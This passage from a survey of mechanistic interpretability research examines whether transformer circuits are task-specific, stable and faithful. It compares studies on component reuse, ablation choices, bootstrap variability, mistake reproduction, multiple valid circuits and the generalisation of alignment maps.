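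It can also separate prompts whose circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, it perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the circuit found on either kind scores 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. The scores used for grouping evidently reflect the form of a prompt as well as the mechanism behind the answer. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis and test it by running the group's circuit on prompts from the other groups.

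## Do different tasks have different circuits?

A circuit may stay faithful on every variant of its task and still explain little about that task, because the same components may appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks. Tasks may share components because the model solves them with one algorithm, which would make the model easier to understand, or because those components do general work that every task needs.

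### Related tasks that share components

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give the hopeful answer that different tasks can share circuit components. They argue that if a model handled every task differently, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task where the prompt lists three objects ("a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter") and asks for the colour of one. They traced both circuits in GPT-2 medium with path patching between attention heads and left the MLP blocks running.

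Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) belong to both. Both circuits use types of head already known from GPT-2 small to detect a repeated word and to copy the answer, but they differ in the step between. In IOI, inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads towards the right colour by passing on which object the question is about.

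GPT-2 medium always answers a Colored Objects prompt with one of the three listed colours, but is right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and one negative mover head, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone proves little, because the intervention used knowledge of which colours were wrong. The mover heads provide better evidence. Although the researchers did not alter them, these heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

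For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two less similar tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and in the other task it names a country's capital. The Colored Objects circuit contains only four of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit and four of the 16 in the capitals circuit. These shares are much smaller than 78%, partly because about half the components in each of the two new circuits are MLP blocks, which the searches for IOI and Colored Objects left out. Among attention heads alone, the overlap is four out of nine for Greater-Than and four out of seven for capitals. Related tasks still share more heads, but the difference is smaller than in the published percentages.

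The overlap also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, IOI and Colored Objects share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still act as mover heads on Colored Objects prompts, so the tasks may share a method even though their most important heads differ.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares three clearly related tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, four attention heads matter for all three, and removing any one of them from a task's circuit lowers the circuit's performance by 28–79%. One of these heads detects items that follow each other in order, and another promotes the next item. The researchers found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B. When they ablated the heads in any one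 of that model's three circuits, it got 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions wrong, compared with 20–33% when they ablated random heads. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But all the prompts in this comparison involved numbers, so the same result could come from heads that the model needs for any text.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last items. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than most at performing other operations, so overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit for one operation can perform another.

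Even a direct test can mislead when two tasks have similar answers. The copying circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on the swapping task, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different outputs. Combining circuits was more successful. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which writes the last item twice, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. However, the model was trained only on ten closely related operations, which makes it unusually likely to reuse its parts, and Mondorf and colleagues leave open whether larger models do the same.

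### Testing consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task requires. They propose two further tests. A circuit is *consistent* if it contains mostly the same units from one prompt to the next, and *specific* if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

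The researchers chose six tasks, some of them unrelated: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with two to four billion parameters. For each task, they took 1,000 training prompts, scored every unit of the model on each prompt, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

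They repeated this with two kinds of unit and two scoring methods. The units were whole components (234 to 1,188 per model) or single neurons inside the MLP blocks (229,376 to 350,208 per model). One scoring method was EAP-IG, applied to units instead of edges. The other was relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but calculates the gradient with modified rules that preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

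The reuse score measures consistency:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i and S is the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 56 of them belong to the task's circuit, that prompt contributes 0.8.

Removing any large set of units tends to damage a model, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a *capacity-matched control*, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units of each type. They use zero ablation, which sets the units' outputs to zero. A circuit's necessity is the extra accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy. They measure all accuracies on 200 new prompts per task.

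The *specificity gap* for a task A is

gap = (drop on A after ablating A's circuit) − (mean drop on A after ablating each of the other five circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 percentage points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers it by an average of 59, the gap is one point. The addition circuit is then necessary for addition, but barely more so than the circuits for other tasks, such as answering science questions.

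| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The choice of ablation does not explain this, because with mean ablation the gaps were still much smaller for components (1.6 and 6.9 points) than for neurons (36.1 and 30.7 points). However, both reuse figures depend on the rule that a unit must appear in the circuits for half the prompts. Under EAP-IG, mean reuse of components fell to 38.5% when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit, and reuse of neurons was already below 2% at a threshold of 75%.

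Some tasks don't fit this pattern. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, so addition has some components of its own. For the other five tasks, ablating these components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. Among the neuron circuits, IOI is an exception, because ablating its circuit didn't change accuracy on the task. Boolean logic had low necessity with both kinds of unit, but some of the models did little better than guessing on it, so they had little accuracy to lose.

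The researchers repeated the tests in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders as the units. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with a gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7%, and had about a tenth as many units. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

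The features may also explain why the IOI circuit failed. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top-scoring features of each individual prompt sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the recurring features therefore left out the name-selecting ones, which a researcher would want to explain.

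Features can be very specific when the task is narrow. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating the features for a fact about one country usually left accuracy at or near 100% on other tasks, and even on facts about other countries. Features for changing the form of a verb were less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy to as low as 62–73%.

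### Why a necessary component can explain little

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. If so, ablating them would ruin both addition and IOI without showing how the model adds or chooses a name.

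The other three shared components are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given prompt. Another divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt. The third sends an average of 74% to the body of the prompt, and on three of the tasks a large share goes to the parts that determine the answer: 34% to the digits in a sum, 47% to the truth values in a Boolean expression and 47% to the names in an IOI sentence. This head's behaviour could help explain addition, Boolean logic and IOI, but only together with an account of how the three tasks differ.

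Two tasks can also share a component without sharing a computation. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block. Apart from the two ARC sets, nearly every pair of tasks had close to zero overlap between their neuron circuits, as one would expect if tasks often used different neurons in the same block.

The lack of specificity is partly a result of how circuits are measured, most clearly in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit has room for 24 components, and EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of them, so the circuits for any two tasks must be almost the same. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably disable it on any task. A true capacity-matched control is also impossible, because 26 blocks can't be divided into two separate sets of more than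 13. The high necessity of these circuits may therefore be partly due to the number of blocks removed.

RelP selects more attention heads, so it gives a fairer test. With RelP, the two Gemma models had specificity gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps in the three Llama and Qwen models stayed between −1.0 and 1.1. Component circuits in those three models therefore lack specificity under both methods. But RelP's component circuits had a mean necessity of only 0.11, so ablating them did little more harm than ablating random components.

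The two methods often include different components in a circuit. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits have a mean overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have a mean overlap of 0.56. A circuit's contents thus depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Rai and colleagues found mean overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task, though they counted edges instead of components.

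However, circuits for unrelated tasks can have few edges in common. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used EAP-IG to find edge circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Each circuit was just large enough to keep 85% of the model's performance. The median edge overlap between tasks was only 0.11, although every circuit contained every MLP block. Excluding the parts common to all the circuits shrank them by half or more, but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

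Related tasks again had more similar circuits. The circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking overlapped by 0.27 on average, which extends the finding by Merullo and colleagues to newer models. Most overlaps remained low when Hanna and colleagues counted components instead of edges, so the type of unit can't fully explain why their results differ from Li and Subramani's. The two studies also used different tasks, circuit sizes and metrics, so their overlap figures are not directly comparable.

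Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.14 or less, whether both tasks tested grammar and word meaning, both tested reasoning and knowledge, or there was one of each kind. In the mixed-task experiment described earlier, circuits for addition and entity binding also failed on each other's prompts. This is compatible with the ablation results, because ablating a circuit shows whether other tasks need its components, while running it alone shows whether those components are enough. All the tasks could need the same MLP blocks, but each could also need different heads and edges around them.

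Circuit discovery can separate two mechanisms when a model has them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The models had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations in six of these models confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuit discovery then produced circuits for the two rules that differed both in structure and in what they could do. The researchers also warn against inferring separate mechanisms from low overlap alone, since circuits with different structures can perform the same computation.

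### Is reuse a fault or a way of generalising?

In reply to their own criticism, Li and Subramani argue that the demand for specificity assumes each task should have its own circuit, whereas training may favour operations that serve many tasks. A model that can find and copy an item from any list doesn't have to learn IOI and Colored Objects separately, and it may also handle new tasks. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake. Merullo and colleagues likewise hope to explain models using a fairly small number of general components.

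This reply holds only if the shared components do the same job in each task, which a list of components can't establish. Merullo and colleagues examined what the shared heads in their study attended to and copied, then changed some of them to see whether the others responded as predicted. Nobody has done the same for the 14 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B. Two tasks may also share components only because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that the heads shared by its two "yes" or "no" tasks might weigh the evidence or might only help to produce the answer. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the three multiple-choice tasks had some of the most similar RelP circuits.

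If most of the components a model uses for addition are general, it is misleading to call them "the addition circuit". To explain addition, researchers would have to show how the model combines these general components when it adds.

### Editing a model through its circuits

Specificity matters most to anyone who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Some editing methods alter particular weight matrices to change a stored fact. Li and Subramani warn that such edits may affect other behaviours if the same matrices support many tasks, and cite earlier studies in which edits had unintended effects. Lan and colleagues warn of the same risk for tasks with shared circuits. A test of necessity measures only the task the researcher wants to change, so it can't rule out these side effects. The researcher also has to measure unrelated tasks and compare the damage with the damage from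 ablating other tasks' circuits.

Smaller units make edits more selective, but the edits still affect other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neuron or feature circuit for addition, colour questions or either ARC set removed 55–100% of the model's accuracy on that task. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26–31% of the model's accuracy on these four tasks. An edit can also fail to change the behaviour it targets. In IOI, removing the features that recur across prompts left the behaviour intact.

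Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in the model's activations instead of a whole component. The repair of Colored Objects was similarly narrow, changing only where four heads attended, on prompts for which the experimenters already knew the wrong answers. It introduced no new mistakes on that task. To make it a lasting edit, they would need a way to apply the change on Colored Objects prompts without altering what the same heads do on IOI.

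## Does the circuit depend on how it is measured, and is there only one?

A circuit's faithfulness score can change a great deal when researchers ablate the rest of the model in a different way, and repeated searches on one task can return circuits that share hardly any edges. The comparisons so far have not accounted for either problem.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual edges, leaving only the circuit's connections intact, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores generally fell when they used resample ablation instead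 of mean ablation, or when they took the mean over a smaller reference set.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging gives (75% + 150%) / 2 = 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation; the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts on which it overshoots offset those on which it falls short.

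More recent measurements show that the choice of ablation can reverse which circuit appears more faithful. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the original IOI circuit with circuits from edge pruning, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Under mean ablation, the original circuit was much closer to the full model, with a faithfulness of 0.96 against 1.49 for the edge-pruning circuits (a score of 1 matches the full model). Under resample ablation, the edge-pruning circuits were much closer, scoring 1.00 against 0.64.

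Miller and colleagues explain the disagreement with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known, because its designers compiled a program into the weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its edges only for information about token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every prompt. Earlier researchers had treated the edges required under zero ablation as the true circuit but searched for it with resample ablation, and the search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

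The same applies to IOI. A circuit tested with zero ablation must include the parts of the model that indicate the next word is a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so a circuit tested that way can leave those parts out. A reader of the paper's blog version pointed out that averages over ordinary web text would not supply it, and this was accepted in the reply.

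Some choices about how to test a circuit have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested at the level of edges. Many researchers instead keep all outgoing connections from such a circuit's components during the test, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models and found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

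### How much circuits vary between samples

Even with a fixed ablation, the circuit depends on which prompts the researcher uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search then keeps the edges with the highest average effects, so a small change in an average can add an edge to the circuit or remove it.

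Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original dataset and equal to it in size, to see how much the circuits changed. They did this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb), in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found between circuits from two halves of a dataset. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

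Newly generated datasets gave a higher overlap of 0.79, which is surprising because new prompts should differ more than resampled ones. A likely reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, so it carries less information than a new dataset of the same size. The bootstrap overlap of 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how unstable a circuit found on a full dataset is. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8.

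The circuit also depends on the settings of the search. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found Greater-Than circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer either. Two IOI circuits in the same model shared only one edge, but this is weaker evidence. All the IOI circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits this poor can be expected to differ.

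### Putting error bounds on a score

A researcher can at least state how precisely an experiment has measured a score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a method for this. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, then samples from both and gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over the whole declared population. If the number of trials n is fixed in advance, the sample average lies within

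√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability of at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this is ±0.030.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing, which invalidates this bound. To correct for this, Asiaee divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible stopping points, replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at trial n. These values add up to δ, so the bounds hold at every trial simultaneously. The resulting interval is wider, at ±0.070 after 2,000 trials.

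A second construction gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each trial on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 units. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin after 2,000 trials to about ±0.005.

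Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their original activations in a run on the counterfactual prompt. On average, this recovered 96–97% of the original logit difference. For the set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 trials to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to establish at least 0.95. The simpler bound needed 1,875 trials to establish 0.90. If the researcher picks the best of many circuits, the bounds need a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of candidates.

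Even with a narrow interval, a score applies only to the test that produced it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept half the units of one layer. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when the probability of swapping a unit's activation in each trial was 0.1, but only 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. The score also has to be bounded, so the IOI test counts any recovery above 100% as 100% and can't detect the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. The high score for only three heads doesn't mean that they can perform the task alone, because their restored activations already contain the results of the model's earlier computations.

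### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains how a model chooses its answers should give the same wrong answers as the model, not only the same right ones. Average faithfulness is a poor test of this because the model is usually right. On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on every prompt except those 884. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the prompts it got wrong.

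The table gives the results under mean ablation. The last column covers only correct answers that the model gave with about the same confidence as its mistakes.

| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is wrong | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is right, matched for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 0.96 | 15.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
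| ACDC | 1.17 | 11.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 41.7% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| Edge pruning | 1.49 | 11.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

The three automated searches were meant to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, but the circuits they found failed to reproduce most of those mistakes. EAP-IG did best, with a circuit of 6,498 edges, a fifth of the graph. Giving the mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on mistakes from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

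Circuits may agree with the model less often on its mistakes because many of those mistakes are close calls, where any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer for which the gap between the model's two highest logits was about the same. On IOI, the difference in agreement shrank but remained large for all four circuits, so close calls explain only part of it. On a set of difficult science questions, close calls could account for the whole difference. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B gave the model's answer on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong, but the first figure fell to 46.7% when the researchers matched the questions for confidence.

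Zhang and colleagues also searched for heads that, when restored at particular token positions, would make the original IOI circuit reproduce more of the model's mistakes. The final version added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name, by enough to cause the same loss on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

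The added heads work largely through heads that were already in the circuit. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the full model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The added heads let information about the object, "bone", reach the S-inhibition heads, which weakens the signal that normally steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Replacing the information from the object with what the model computes for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The original circuit describes a real mechanism but omits some inputs that have little effect on the average score and a large effect on particular answers. The extension gained 137 agreements with the full model and lost 106, so total agreement barely reflects the improvement.

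### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Adding heads to a circuit makes sense if there is one true circuit to complete. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that there often isn't. They give every edge in GPT-2 small a learnable score that determines the probability of keeping it, and set the contribution of every other edge to zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to minimise

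L = L_fidelity + λ₁L_sparsity + λ₂L_complete + λ₃L_overlap

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises the number of edges. The third penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. The last term penalises edges that an earlier search chose. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the graph. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, which is roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share. Pairs of circuits for several grammar tasks and a Python documentation task overlapped by 5–11%.

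Twenty searches on IOI gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges alone could perform the task with more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest working subset of the 11 and found a chain of three edges. It runs from the token vectors to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the logits. With everything else set to zero, the chain is right on 86.7% of prompts.

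Only a circuit that must handle both name orders needs these three edges. Removing them from the other IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues searched separately on each name order, they found sparse, working circuits for both without any of the three edges. This fits the evidence from Franco and colleagues that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two orders.

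Chen and colleagues also give a proof that such alternatives should exist. A large model has an enormous number of possible edge sets, many of which add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a margin γ, changing every logit by less than γ/2 can't change which answer comes first. The proof assumes that edge effects are roughly linear and leaves out the normalisation steps, so it gives reason to expect many accurate circuits in a real model but doesn't guarantee them.

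Researchers can count the alternative circuits in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier study by Méloux's group, examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways. Alignment maps in the same network were not unique either.

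The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because each gate had less spare capacity. Language models learn many more tasks but are also much larger, so these results don't settle how many circuits a language model has for one task.

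### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy can also appear only after a component is ablated, as with the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues describe a related finding from 2023, the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for the loss of an important attention head or layer. This self-repair can make an important component look unimportant when it is ablated alone.

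Chen and colleagues claim instead that their alternative circuits are all active while the intact model runs. Their accuracy scores can't establish this. Running a circuit with 4% of the edges means removing the other 96%, and a backup mechanism that is inactive in the intact model would also take over after so much damage.

Another of their results suggests that the two circuits are not independent routes to the answer. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were a separate route in the intact model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed.

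### Does the intact model use the circuits a search finds?

A more general objection to circuits found by optimisation is that the search may create a new solution instead of uncovering the model's own. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns of this for pruning under zero or mean ablation. Choosing which parts of a network to keep is itself a form of training. Work on the "strong lottery ticket hypothesis" suggests that a large enough network with random weights contains subnetworks that can do a task, so a search could find a working circuit for something the model never learned.

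*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found evidence that a pruned model can perform a task differently from the original. It tested the pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) on transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. The method learns a mask that keeps both the task loss and the number of nodes low. Pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. On sensible tasks, the pruned model could lack attention patterns that were important in the original, and some nodes played different roles in the two models.

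The three-edge IOI circuit looks like another case. Its attention head appears to be one of the two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score in the intact model. The circuit keeps only the edge that supplies the content the head copies, and none of the edges that determine where it attends, so the head must attend equally to every token. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, leaving the right name with the higher score. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for how the circuit succeeds without the S-inhibition heads or the regular name movers. The mechanism would be a real property of the weights, but not the way the model normally does the task.

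Stricter searches also find circuits that vary less. When Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning several times on IOI and rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When they required the circuit to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34. They also varied the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer. Of the edges selected in at least one run, 29% appeared in every run with counterfactual ablation, compared with 4% with zero ablation. Much of the variety therefore comes from loose tests that many different circuits can pass, but not all of it, because some remains under the stricter tests.

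Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence on whether a task has only one circuit. In their task, the model receives a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. They drew the words from one of four bands, defined by frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of bands. Using ACDC with resample ablation, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands confirmed that the model represented the information in the same way across bands.

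These circuits were therefore different samples of one mechanism. They shared a stable core, and the rest was interchangeable. This may also partly explain the IOI results of Chen and colleagues, given how well their 11 common edges performed. A researcher can look for such a core by repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

According to the XOR study, having several valid circuits may be harmless if the aim is only to predict or control the model's behaviour. A circuit that passes the relevant test is then good enough. Having several circuits matters more when the researcher claims to know how the model reaches its answer, because two circuits that imply conflicting explanations can both pass the test.

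### What overlap can show about two tasks

If two circuits for IOI can share only 4% of their edges, a 4% overlap between the circuits for IOI and addition is no evidence that the model handles the two tasks differently. Overlap between tasks is informative only when compared with the overlap between repeated searches on one task, using the same method, circuit size and ablation. The method must be the same because EAP-IG and RelP often produce different circuits for a single task.

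Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11 between the circuits for different tasks, far below the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found between resampled circuits for the same task. Both studies used EAP-IG, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the low overlap between tasks, although the models and circuit sizes differed. But resampling shows only how much the results of one search vary, not how different a circuit could be if the search avoided the first circuit's edges, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

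The low cross-task faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues reported is better evidence of a difference than the circuits' low overlap, because it comes from running each circuit on the other task. But it shows only that those particular circuits don't transfer. A search on both tasks together might still find one that does.

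## Do alignment maps hold beyond the inputs they were fitted on?

An alignment map is a more specific claim than a circuit because it assigns a meaning to part of the activations. That claim can be wrong on new inputs even if it passed every test on the old ones. This can happen most simply when two inputs are always equal in the test data, because interventions drawn from that data cannot show which of them the output depends on.

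A forum post from 2026, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a minimal example. A network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an internal variable X₃ and from there to the output X₅, so X₂ doesn't affect the output. The candidate algorithm copies its input Y₁ to Y₂ and then to its output Y₃. Suppose a researcher correctly matches Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅, but wrongly matches Y₁ with X₂.

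If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), this mapping passes every test on the intermediate variable. On (0, 0), for example, setting Y₂ to 1 makes the algorithm output 1, and setting X₃ to 1 makes the network output 1. The mistake appears on the input (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 but the algorithm, which reads X₂, outputs 0. Changing X₂ by itself would also expose the mistake, but that creates an input that isn't in the data. Prompts built from templates often contain such coincidences. If every IOI prompt began with the indirect object, no swap between prompts could distinguish a variable for "the name that occurs once" from a variable for "the first name".

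One reader replied that the problem is general, because for any mapping that is valid on a finite set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on one more. The poster agreed and added that researchers should work out which assumptions would rule such networks out. But the poster's main complaint was that the mapping is wrong about the cause even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Another reader suggested adding the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The poster answered that this would make the predictions correct, but the explanation still wouldn't describe the mechanism well.

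*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interchange interventions check for a regularity across pairs of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well an alignment holds for the kind of pairs the researcher sampled. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) distinguishes mappings that hold in a single environment, in all possible environments, and in a restricted set of relevant ones. Only the last is a realistic aim for a language model, and checking whether an alignment meets it requires testing on inputs that differ from those used to fit it.

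### Price tagging in Alpaca

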